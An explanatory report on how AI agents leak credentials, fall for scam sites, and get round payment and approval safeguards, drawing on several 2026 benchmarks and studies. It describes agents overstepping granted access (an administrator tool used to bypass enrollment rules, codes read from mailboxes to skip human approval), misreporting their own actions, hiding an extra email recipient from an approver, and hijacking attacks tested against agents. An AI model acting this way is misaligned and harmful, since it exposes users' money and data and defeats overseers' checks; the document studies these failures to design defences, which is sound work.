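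The high rates of uncompleted logins in the inbox test are also less alarming than they look. Nobody had asked the agent to sign in, and many users would prefer that it report the message and wait. The leaks are harder to excuse, because those agents signed in unasked and gave the login details to a fake page.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether agents could avoid a fake link and finish a genuine task through the real site. GPT-5-mini did best, succeeding in 27.7% of cases, but it leaked in another 10.4%. Opus 4.8 never leaked, but it didn't finish the task in any case. If the fake message is about a real bill, such an agent protects the user's password, but the user may still miss the due date.

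The agents in this test could read the passwords they were protecting. If the sign-in form hid the password from the model, as it does in OpenAI's cloud browser, the agent would have no password to submit.

### Recognizing a fake page and using it anyway

Models are good at recognizing phishing when asked to look for it. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 caught 99.6% of phishing websites, and 98.7% of the sites it flagged were phishing. But an agent told to open a document or place an order has not been asked to check for phishing, and it may never examine the page's address.

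*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on rebuilt versions of 363 scam websites. When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the models identified 97% of the scams. When given an ordinary task on the same sites, they stopped and warned the user in only 75% of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate of completing the payment or other harmful step, at 11% of runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest, at 35%. When asked, the models could identify 95% of the sites that had deceived them.

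In 45% of the runs where the scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. It usually justified continuing by saying that the user had asked for the task. Wu and colleagues also added one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams. Across three models, this cut the scam success rate by 24 percentage points and the completion rate for tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points. The models could therefore recognize many more scams than they acted on, and a reminder often led them to avoid the scam.

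The agents were much more careful with secrets than with money. They went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a digital wallet. When the user's instructions included a password, code or recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it. Safety training may have taught models that passwords are secret, whereas paying is a normal part of shopping.

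This 2% is hard to reconcile with the leak rates in CredLeakBench. GPT-5.6 Luna, which was in both tests, fell for 6% of ScamWorld's credential-phishing sites but leaked credentials in half of the CredLeakBench cases where the user told it to sign in. One likely reason is that ScamWorld always shows a sign of fraud on the page before the final step, whereas in CredLeakBench the address was often the only clue, and the user had supplied the link. Agents in ScamWorld seldom relied on the address, and hiding it made little difference to their results. They may be better at noticing suspicious requests than suspicious addresses. Neither test included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

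1Password's benchmark, the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), gives another reason for the gap. It tested eight models from early 2026 or earlier in 30 workplace scenarios with simulated email, web pages and a password vault. In most scenarios, the user made a reasonable request and following it led the agent into a dangerous situation, without anyone having planted instructions for the agent. Average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model made at least one critical error in every run, such as entering a password on a phishing page.

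In one scenario, Opus 4.6 opened a link to a shared document, took the user's password from the vault and submitted it to a fake Microsoft login page. It correctly explained that the address was fake, but only after it had submitted the password. Such a warning might still give the user time to change the password.

1Password then gave the models about 1,200 words of security guidance, including an instruction to check an address before opening it. Critical errors across all models and runs fell from 287 to 10. The average score on the shared-document scenario rose from 13% to 100%.

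1Password sells a password manager and wants agents to get their credentials from it, so it has an interest in showing that agents need help and that help works. It also wrote both the test and the guidance. The guidance doesn't mention any of the scenarios, but the company knew which mistakes it wanted to prevent, and the guidance may work less well on others. Meller doesn't report how often the guidance made models turn down legitimate requests, as caution did in CredLeakBench. The company has published the scenarios, the guidance and the scoring code, so others can check the results.

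### Passing on a secret found in a document

All eight models failed one SCAM scenario. A colleague had emailed notes from a planning meeting, and the user asked the agent to forward them to a coworker who had joined late. The notes contained database passwords and access keys. Every model forwarded the notes in every run without mentioning the passwords.

When given the guidance to read material before sharing it, six of the eight models caught the passwords in all three runs. GPT-4.1 Mini caught them in two runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. The agent had to notice that a harmless request would also send passwords the user probably didn't mean to share. Checking web addresses would not have helped, because no website was involved.

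The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes looked for similar leaks in a joint evaluation in June 2026. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 routine tasks, including preparing for a new employee, handling a refund and booking a flight. No attacker took part, although one simulated customer was pushy. The tasks covered five kinds of failure:

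- not recognizing sensitive data, such as a password
- sharing information with the wrong audience
- breaking a written rule on handling data
- collecting or sharing more than the task needs
- opening records or systems outside the task

Each institute designed six tasks, and both ran all 12 in environments they had built separately. They tested three unnamed models, two closed (A and B) and one open (C). Each model did every task ten times in each environment. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. The table combines the two institutes' published counts, leaving out runs that hit a limit. The safety counts also leave out runs with nothing to grade.

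| Model | Met every correctness criterion | Met every safety criterion | Met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C | 52% | 45% | 22% |

The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in each set of tasks, but a single mistake was enough to fail a run. Even the best model did a task both correctly and safely less than half the time. The results also depended on the environment. On the tasks designed in Singapore, Model B met every criterion in 58% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of Korea's.

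Baek and colleagues reviewed sample runs and concluded that agents generally protected obvious secrets, such as passwords and access keys, but did worse when the context was less clear. In the technical-support task, for example, agents included a customer's access tokens in an email to a colleague. A token can work like a password, but the agents seem to have treated an internal email as safe.

Two of Korea's tasks suggest that this general verdict may be too favorable. In one, agents wrote security reports for the public, and in the other, they moved software settings from a private store to a public one. The source material included tokens and keys, along with server addresses and other internal details. No model met every safety criterion in more than 10% of its runs on either task, though a failed run didn't necessarily expose a key.

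People checked about 10% of the runs to test the AI grader's reliability. They disagreed with it on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 18 of 408 in Korea's. Because each run had many criteria, even Singapore's three disagreements affected about 8% of the sampled runs. The graders in the earlier joint exercise had disagreed with people about a quarter of the time, so asking the grader narrow factual questions probably helped.

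Most of the remaining disputes were about interpretation. In one run, the agent had to summarize a list of software issues without revealing secrets, but read only the titles. The AI grader marked the agent safe because no secret had leaked. The human grader marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never opened the text that contained the secrets. The human grader's judgment is better because it doesn't reward an agent for skipping the work.

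Agents may also give information to someone who has no right to it. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which 20 researchers tried to make agents misbehave. Each agent had one owner, but it also had an email account and could talk to several people on a chat server. One agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email. When asked for the whole email instead, it sent it, including the number and bank and medical details. Another agent gave someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine unrelated to that person.

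In a third case, someone other than the owner told an agent a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After that person pressed the agent to delete the email containing the password, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. But the message was still in the online mailbox, and the owner could no longer use the agent's email.

These are case studies, and Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often such failures happen. They also let people other than the owner talk to the agents, against the recommendations for OpenClaw, the software they used. The agents in these three cases ran on Kimi K2.5, so the cases are weak evidence about other models.

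As with the Social Security number and the meeting notes, a model may protect a secret when the request names it but release it as part of something larger. Training a model to refuse requests for passwords doesn't address this, because nobody in these cases asks for a password. The agent, or software that checks its messages, has to look at what is about to be sent.

### Using access the user didn't mean to give

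An agent that is already logged in can misuse its access without revealing a credential. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact details it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The study covers 25,207 runs with 13 models and no attacker, using tasks where the extra access was useful but never necessary. Each model's rate of overstepping was similar across repeated tests, which suggests a stable tendency more than chance. Most often, agents overstepped by collecting too much data early in the task.

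It can be hard to decide how much access is too much. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent uses with the minimum needed to do literally what the user asked. In its banking example, a user asks an agent to check a balance. An agent that also looked at upcoming bills would fail, although some users might be glad to learn that a payment was about to exceed their balance. The paper acknowledges this. Its counts measure extra access, which is not necessarily harmful.

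Choosing a more powerful tool than the job requires is easier to judge. In a case from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), an agent had to enroll a student in a course. When a temporary fault made the ordinary tool fail, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrollment rules, though it could have tried again or reported the problem. An agent that pays bills might do something similar if it had an administrator's login and the normal payment page stopped working.

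Users usually give an agent permission to use an account without specifying what it may do there, and agents tend to interpret that permission broadly.

### What a one-time code proves

Two-factor login asks for a password and then for evidence of something the user has, often a phone. If the phone generates the code, an app on it shares a secret key with the service. Both combine the key with a value that changes, such as the time, and the service checks that the results match:

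code = f(secret key, current time or counter)

A correct one-time code proves possession and control of the device or app that produced it, according to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. A code sent to a phone shows that someone controls the phone. Neither proves who typed the code, what they intend to do or whether they are on the right website. NIST classes both kinds of code as not resistant to phishing, because a person can type a valid code into a fake page.

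When an agent can read and enter a one-time code, a correct code doesn't show that the account holder is present, because the service receives the same digits whoever enters them. Expiry limits don't help much, since NIST allows up to 10 minutes for a code sent to a device and an agent may need only seconds.

NIST's rules allow a code to arrive on the same device that the user is logging in from, but the device must not pass information between the two channels without the user's participation. An agent that copies a code from a message into a login page would break this rule.

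NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also forbid services from emailing this kind of login code. They still allow emailed codes for confirming an address or recovering an account, so an agent with access to the mailbox could read those even if the service followed the rules. The guidelines apply to people using US government systems, and many commercial services still email login codes.

*I-HITL*, a study from Cornell Tech and Yale (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), found that leading models often bypassed a human-approval step that relied on codes sent to an email account the models could read.

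Giving an agent both the password and the code also removes much of the benefit of having two factors. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing a user's password and a separate 5% chance of getting a valid code. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If the agent can read both the password and the one-time code, one successful attack on it may be enough to break into the account. If that attack had a 5% chance of success, a break-in would be 20 times as likely as when the attacker had to steal the two separately. These numbers are invented, but the password and code no longer protect the account independently, however carefully the user chose the password.

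When a one-time code is on a separate device that the agent can't read, entering the code still shows that someone with the device took part. But the user then has to be available whenever the agent needs to log in, which is inconvenient for work that runs overnight.

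## What would show that a safeguard works?

A good test shows that an agent with the safeguard does less harm than one without it and can still do its job. Companies often report the result as a single percentage, which depends on what the testers counted, who or what judged each run, how many tries the attacker had, and how many of the attacks were distinct.

### What to count

A refusal in text, an attempted tool call, an executed call and a forbidden result are different events. An authorization check can block an attempted call. An executed call changes something, such as a bank balance, but the change may be allowed. A forbidden result is a change that the user or the rules don't allow, such as a payment to a fraudster.

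Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks on a payment agent with an imperfect authorization check. These figures are invented:

| What the agent did | Runs | Refused in text | Attempted a payment | Payment executed | Forbidden payee paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused and did nothing else | 700 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Asked a question | 20 | No | No | No | No |
| Refused, but attempted a forbidden payment that the check blocked | 60 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
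| Refused, but paid a forbidden payee | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempted a forbidden payment that the check blocked | 90 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paid an approved payee | 100 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paid a forbidden payee | 20 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 770 | 280 | 130 | 30 |

The agent failed to refuse in 23% of runs, attempted a payment in 28%, completed one in 13% and paid a forbidden payee in 3%. All four rates are correct, so a company selling the agent might advertise the 3%, while one selling authorization checks might prefer the 28%. The check itself stopped 150 of 180 forbidden attempts, or 83%, which neither figure shows. The GAP measure described earlier would count only the 70 runs in which the agent refused but still made a forbidden attempt.

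An agent's account of what it did can't replace a record of its actions. In a flight-booking task run by Baek and colleagues, an agent said that a payment had gone through while the browser still showed the payment form. It then added the unconfirmed flights to the user's calendar. In a refund task, an agent told a customer about an internal risk flag and then reported that it had kept the flag private.

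An agent can also look safe because it fails before it reaches the risky step. Baek and colleagues excluded safety criteria that an agent never got far enough to meet or break, and reported the share they excluded. For Model C on the Korean tasks, that share was 2.5% in Singapore's environment and 19.1% in Korea's. Without that figure, readers couldn't tell how much of the test the model's safety score covered.

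Averages can hide how serious the failures are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted instructions for five tasks in material read by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One task was to send a stranger a harmless email, and another was to send a stranger a two-factor login code. The average gives both the same weight, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

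### Who decides what happened

A fixed rule gives the same verdict every time, but its accuracy depends on the record it checks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same attacks on three small chat models in several ways. For attacks that used languages with little training data, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successful, while an AI judge counted 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed merely translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, so the phrase search could count them as successes.

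A rule that reads completed payments avoids this mistake. But it can't decide whether an email revealed too much, and testers often use an AI judge for such questions. Uchibeke had two AI judges review the APort Vault runs and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare. If two judges each flag 2% of runs at random, they will agree on about 96% of runs, nearly always because neither flagged the run. If they instead agree on 97%, kappa is only about 0.23.

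The judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.77 overall, but ranged from 0.99 at Level 1 to 0.17 at Level 3. Payment requests were very rare at Level 3, so a few disagreements could have lowered kappa sharply. The judges may still have agreed on most runs at that level, but their verdicts on the few unusual ones were unreliable.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, so Uchibeke compared them with the payment records. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the confirmed outcomes. Mistral Medium 3.5 missed 3,356 of them (35.6%). At most 140 of these misses were forbidden transfers at Levels 2 to 4, because there were only 140 such transfers in total. The rest came from Levels 1 and 5, where the scoring counted every completed payment. At Level 5, most payments made without the authorization check went to the bank's own addresses, so a judge might have classed them as harmless. Some of Mistral's misses may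 therefore reflect a different definition of failure from the one used in the scoring. Uchibeke planned to have people label about 300 runs but didn't finish, so the judges' agreement with people is unknown.

In the government institutes' joint exercise, AI judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, Seah and colleagues report that the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some judges also passed agents that had started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as a failure.

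Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested four AI judges against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance. Another AI judge had already flagged all the labeled answers as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, so the four judges would probably do better on a full set of answers.

A judge's errors can make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express this as:

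measured rate = (detection rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of error on each. False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, a judge that catches every failure but raises false alarms on 2% of safe runs will report a rate of about 3%.

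When the harm is a payment, testers should use the payment record. For other harms, they can make an AI judge's task easier by asking it narrow questions. Baek and colleagues, for instance, asked whether an email disclosed any access keys instead of whether it disclosed anything sensitive, and had the judge check the email the agent actually sent. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and type of attack, since an overall figure can hide differences in accuracy that distort a comparison.

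### How many tries

The earlier calculation for repeated transfer requests has a general form. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, their AI judge found no successes with one answer per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 answers per request. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)* also found that testing each prompt only a few times substantially underestimates the risk.

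More tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If its errors are independent, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Schwinn and colleagues found that some of the apparent success of attacks relying on many tries came from such mistakes.

Comparisons are fair only if the attackers get similar numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first could succeed with any of up to 392 answers per request, while the second had only one answer. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

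The formula also assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail on every request. Two agents could each fail 1% of the time on a set of 100 harmful requests, one because it has a 1% chance of failing on any request, and the other because it always fails on one request and never on the rest. After 100 tries at each request, the first will have failed at least once on about 63 requests and the second on only one.

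When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12. They also found that an attack that was weaker on one try could overtake a stronger one by the 15th, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong for an attacker who keeps trying.

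The messages in an adaptive attack are not independent trials, because the attacker learns from each reply and the chance of success changes. *Cortex (2026)*, a technical report on coding agents, treats the whole attack as one trial with a fixed budget.

Attacks can also be clustered, because one person may reuse an idea many times, and a large number of runs can then make a result look far more precise than it is. In APort Vault, models requested a payment in 37.1% of runs at Levels 2 to 4 without the check. If all 76,842 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. Uchibeke allowed for runs that came from the same attacker session and got a range of 25.7% to 48.8%.

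### What a zero means

A test with no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With the authorization check on, APort Vault recorded no forbidden transfers at Levels 2 to 4. The attacks came from 790 sessions, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 ÷ 790, or about 0.38% of sessions. Using the 69,297 runs instead would give about 0.004%, but those runs replayed the same sessions' attacks on many models, so the session figure is safer. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 separate sessions without a failure, and replaying the old ones on more models wouldn't help.

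The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Almost 98% of the contest's attacks arrived during one week in March 2026, so they can't represent methods that people invented later.

### What else testers need to report

Testers need to report results on harmless tasks alongside attack results, to expose over-refusal. Chen and colleagues included 2,806 harmless tasks in the DTap tests. Testers also need to say why harmless tasks failed. Seah and colleagues found that about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed during execution, which shows poor ability or faulty tools more than excessive caution. A stricter measure is the share of attacked runs in which the agent resists the attack and still finishes the user's task. *Cortex* sets this as a goal but doesn't measure it in live tests, because a marker in the transcript can't prove that the agent did the work.

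Tests of the full product show what users face, while tests of the model alone show what happens if the other layers fail. The effects of the model and the other layers can be hard to separate. Across all of APort Vault's runs, with and without the authorization check, AI companies' filters blocked 582 before the attack reached the model, 538 of them on GPT-6 Astra. Uchibeke counted these as runs without a transfer, so filtering accounts for part of Astra's result.

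Tests also need attackers who adapt to the defense. CAISI's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute developed attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in other simulated settings, including banking. Public contests can also supply attackers who adapt. In one that CAISI helped analyze, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models.

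Results also need a date and the exact version of everything tested. Schwinn and colleagues left out commercial models partly because companies often change or withdraw them without notice. The safeguard's version matters too. Uchibeke tested a local copy of APort's check, which gave the same answers as the online service in a sample of 100 cases. By the rule of three, the two could still differ in up to about 3% of similar cases. One known difference was only in the wording of a denial message at Level 5. The other was that the copy required a code at Level 4 that the published rules didn't enforce, so the zero at Level 4 is evidence for the stricter copy, not for the published version.

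Finally, testers should report signs that a model recognized the test. In Seah and colleagues' English runs, agents appeared to recognize it at least seven times. One submitted an application under a fake identity while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. In Baek and colleagues' flight-booking task, an agent decided it was in a demo and invented a reservation. These agents may have behaved worse because they thought nothing was real, while another model might behave better because it knew someone was watching. More realistic tools make recognition less likely, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so a count of such remarks is a minimum.

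## What can checks outside the model stop?

An authorization check can stop a forbidden payment even if an attacker has fooled the model. In APort Vault, models made 140 forbidden transfers without such a check and none with it. But the check enforces only written rules, so it can't stop a payment that follows those rules but that the user doesn't want.

### How a check handles the plumber's invoice

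Suppose the user allows the agent to pay the plumber once, up to $400, by the end of Friday. The payment software stores this permission where the agent can't change it. After reading the invoice, the agent produces a tool call with an account, an amount and a currency. The software holds the call and compares it with the permission:

allow if (account = plumber's account on file) and (amount ≤ $400) and (time ≤ end of Friday) and (earlier payments under this permission = 0)

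If all four conditions hold, the software sends the payment. If any fails, it blocks the payment or asks the user. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built and tested Agent Step-Up (ASU), a system with these three outcomes. It can, for example, ask the user about new recipients and large amounts. Applying the rules takes about 36 millionths of a second, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

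The software has to check the same details that the bank will act on. ASU rejects calls with unexpected fields or more than one amount, because otherwise it might check one amount while the bank paid another. It also keeps a running total and, by default, asks for fresh approval once a user's agent has taken five actions or spent $200 within ten minutes. A simulated attack that split a large payment into small ones always worked without a running total and never worked with one.

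A check covers only the payments that pass through it. If the agent is also logged in to the bank's website, it may be able to make a transfer there without using the payment tool. This matters because the GAP tests found no sign that blocking forbidden calls made models attempt fewer of them.

The table shows how the check would handle some invented cases.

| Payment the agent requests | Result | Does the user want it? |
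|---|---|---|
| $400 to the plumber's account on file | Allowed | Yes |
| $4,000 to the same account | Blocked | No |
| $400 to a new account given in an email | Blocked, or the user decides | Only if the plumber really changed banks |
| $400 to the plumber for work that was never done | Allowed | No |
| $400 to the plumber for an invoice the user already paid by check | Allowed | No |

Better records could prevent the double payment if they included payments the user made themselves, but no payment record would show that the plumber never did the work. The new account is hard to check because a fraudster and a plumber who has changed banks would send much the same email. The software can ask the user, but the user may need to phone the plumber to find out whether the account is really his.

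### Credentials that can do less

A company can also limit the damage by giving the agent less access. A password manager or secure form hides the password from the model, but the agent can still do anything the logged-in account allows.

Read-only access to a bank account prevents an AI agent from making payments. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access, and most have authorized something similar for AI agents or are moving towards it, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). An agent with read-only access could warn the user that the balance won't cover the plumber's invoice, but it couldn't send the $400. It could still reveal the user's bank history to a stranger.

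Access can also be limited to one action. In ASU, a gateway holds the login for the payment service, and the agent never does. The gateway is software on a separate computer between the agent and the services it uses. It can issue a short-lived token that works once, for one exact action at one service. A thief with the login could empty the account, but the token for the plumber's invoice would let them trigger at most the $400 payment to the plumber.

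Single-use card numbers apply the same idea to shopping, because a thief who copies the number after the purchase can't use it. ChatGPT Wallet's substitute card numbers give some of this protection. Neither helps if the agent picks a dishonest seller, because the payment to that seller still goes through.

### Signed records of what the user authorized

A shop or bank that receives an order from an agent needs evidence that the user agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this with a mandate, a digitally signed record of the user's permission. If the user is present, they see the purchase on a trusted screen and sign it, typically with a key stored in their device's hardware. If they will be away, they can sign limits in advance, such as the payee and a maximum amount. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent similarly uses a chain of signed limits to record what the user authorized.

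Kodathala and colleagues ran several attacks on AP2's published software, which rejected every attempt to redirect a payment or stretch a signed limit. They found two weaknesses in the parts that a company using AP2 has to build or adapt. The sample approval screen shows a name that the seller chose, while the signed record identifies the seller by a separate code, so two sellers can look the same to the user. The software also enforces a total budget only if the company keeps track of earlier purchases. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget can together exceed it.

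They also cite two independent reviews from 2026. One used formal methods, which check a design mathematically, and found consistency problems across AP2 and three other payment protocols. The other argued that a valid AP2 signature doesn't guarantee that the transaction is what the user intended. A signature can settle a dispute about what the user signed, but the user may still have misread the screen, or the seller may never deliver.

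### Approving a description instead of the action

Many companies rely on the user to catch what the rules miss. According to a survey that Kodathala and colleagues cite, 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use include some form of approval before an action. Users can judge the action only by the information on the screen, and in some systems the agent writes that information.

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, acting for an attacker, added a hidden second recipient and left this out of its description of the email. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw only that description, but refused it when they saw a card that ASU had generated from the email's actual details.

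The models judged 23 such attacks in total. The researchers also simulated two kinds of human approver on 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, in which the agent lied about what it was doing. One approver checked everything on the card against the task, and the other believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The table shows the share of attacks that got through.

| Approver | Agent's description only | Card with the agent's explanation | Card without the explanation |
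|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person who compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% | — |
| Simulated person who trusts the explanation | 54% | 54% | 5% |
| 15 language models | 70% | 2% | About 3% |

An accurate card is therefore useless to someone who reads only the agent's explanation next to it. ASU labels the explanation as untrusted and hides it until the user opens it, but leaving it out would be safer for a user who tends to believe it. The language models read the card with or without the explanation.

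Showing an approver more detail can also lead it to refuse harmless requests. The models refused none of these requests when they saw only descriptions, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of the refusals were about placeholder text that the researchers had substituted for real message contents, and without those refusals the rate would have been about 2%. The test included only 11 harmless requests, so the rate in real use could be quite different.

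A screen showing only the payee and amount would be simpler and might be enough for a bank transfer, but agents also send emails and files, where the harm may be in the text or an extra recipient. When the agent's description was honest and a simulated approver sometimes missed details, 20% of attacks succeeded with only the payee and amount on screen, compared with 6% with the full card.

### Tying approval to one exact action

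Even if the user reads the request carefully, the agent may do something else afterwards. A user who approves "this task" or "this session" has not approved a specific payment, so an attacker who controls the agent can change the amount after the approval or use the approval twice. A one-time code has the same weakness, because the digits don't identify what the user is approving.

ASU prevents this by calculating a fingerprint of the action:

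fingerprint = SHA-256(payee, amount, currency and all other details)

SHA-256 is a standard formula that turns the details of an action into a fingerprint, which changes if any detail changes. The user's phone signs the fingerprint together with a number that the system never reuses. The gateway then carries out its own stored copy of the action. If the agent returns with a different amount, the fingerprints don't match and the gateway does nothing. European rules for online payments already require a similar check: the code that authorizes a payment must be tied to the amount and payee that the payer sees, and must stop working if either changes.

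Kodathala and colleagues found that when an approval covered only a session, attacks always succeeded when they changed the action after approval, reused the approval or extended a permission to a new recipient. None of these attacks succeeded against ASU.

They also proved, with a computer-checked proof, that an action can't run under an approval unless the user approved that exact action. The proof makes three assumptions:

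- The user decides from the card, and ignores the agent's explanation.
- An attacker can't register their own device as the user's.
- The approval page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

Removing any one of these assumptions makes an attack possible. The first is about human behavior, so no proof can establish it.

Many developers start from toolkits with weaker approval features. The researchers examined ten toolkits and could test in eight whether the approved action stayed unchanged. It did in three, including OpenAI's, and partly in a fourth. In the other four, someone with access to the paused task or its surrounding software could change the action before it ran. A careful developer can fix this, so the result doesn't show how many finished products have the problem.

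### When there are too many requests

An attacker who controls an agent can keep sending approval requests until the user accepts one. Thieves who have someone's password already do this with phone login prompts, triggering them repeatedly in the hope that the owner will tap "approve". Tying each approval to an exact action doesn't help, because the user does approve the harmful action.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a simulated approver who read the main details but sometimes missed a difference. Without limits on requests, the attack always succeeded. When ASU allowed only one open request per session and blocked the agent after three refusals, among other limits, the attack still succeeded 45–60% of the time, depending on the policy. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the true rates could be well outside this range.

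The earlier formula for repeated tries shows why limits help less than one might expect. If an approver misses one harmful request in five, and sees three before the block, the chance of approving at least one is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The other possible remedy is to ask for approval less often. In a further simulation, each request made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that no longer needed approval, and only about six from attacks the approver accepted. Asking less often made the remaining approvals more reliable, but it also let more attacks through without review.

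Standing permissions, such as a box labelled "allow similar", are another way to reduce approval requests. The tests included an attack that changed the recipient of a payment. When the approver read the main details, offering a standing permission cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. With a careless approver, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one tap also approved later payments.

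All of these approvers were software, and the researchers chose how often they missed details and how quickly they tired. Changing the assumed fatigue changed the ranking of the policies. The results show how flooding could defeat a well-designed approval step, but only a study with real people could measure how often that would happen.

### A channel the agent can't operate

Approval should come through a channel that the agent can neither write to nor answer. Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent also controls the approval. Codes sent to mailboxes that agents could read failed for this reason, and leading models often used them to get around human approval.

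Kodathala and colleagues point to similar failures in the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, where agents were cautious but sought confirmation from the wrong source. One agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, but the person who answered both times was the one who had requested the reset, not the owner. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted a suspicious email but checked it through the account that might have been compromised.

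The approval may not need to come from a second device. In the tests, a confirmation screen on the agent's own computer worked as well as a phone, as long as trusted software controlled the screen. But the tests never let an attacker take over that screen, which is when a phone would matter most. A phone's signature also gives the user something to show a bank in a dispute. For the plumber's invoice, an approval in the bank's own app would meet the same standard if the app shows the amount the bank is about to send and the account it will go to.

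### How banks have responded

Banks control the last step before money moves, and in autumn 2026 several of them decided that customers' agents shouldn't reach it. In September, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks, as Ofonagoro reported in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (2026). The banks were concerned that agents could expose card details and that the technology was developing faster than consumer protections, according to Revell's *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026).

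By mid-October, four of the largest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login. Mills reported that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Agents could see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

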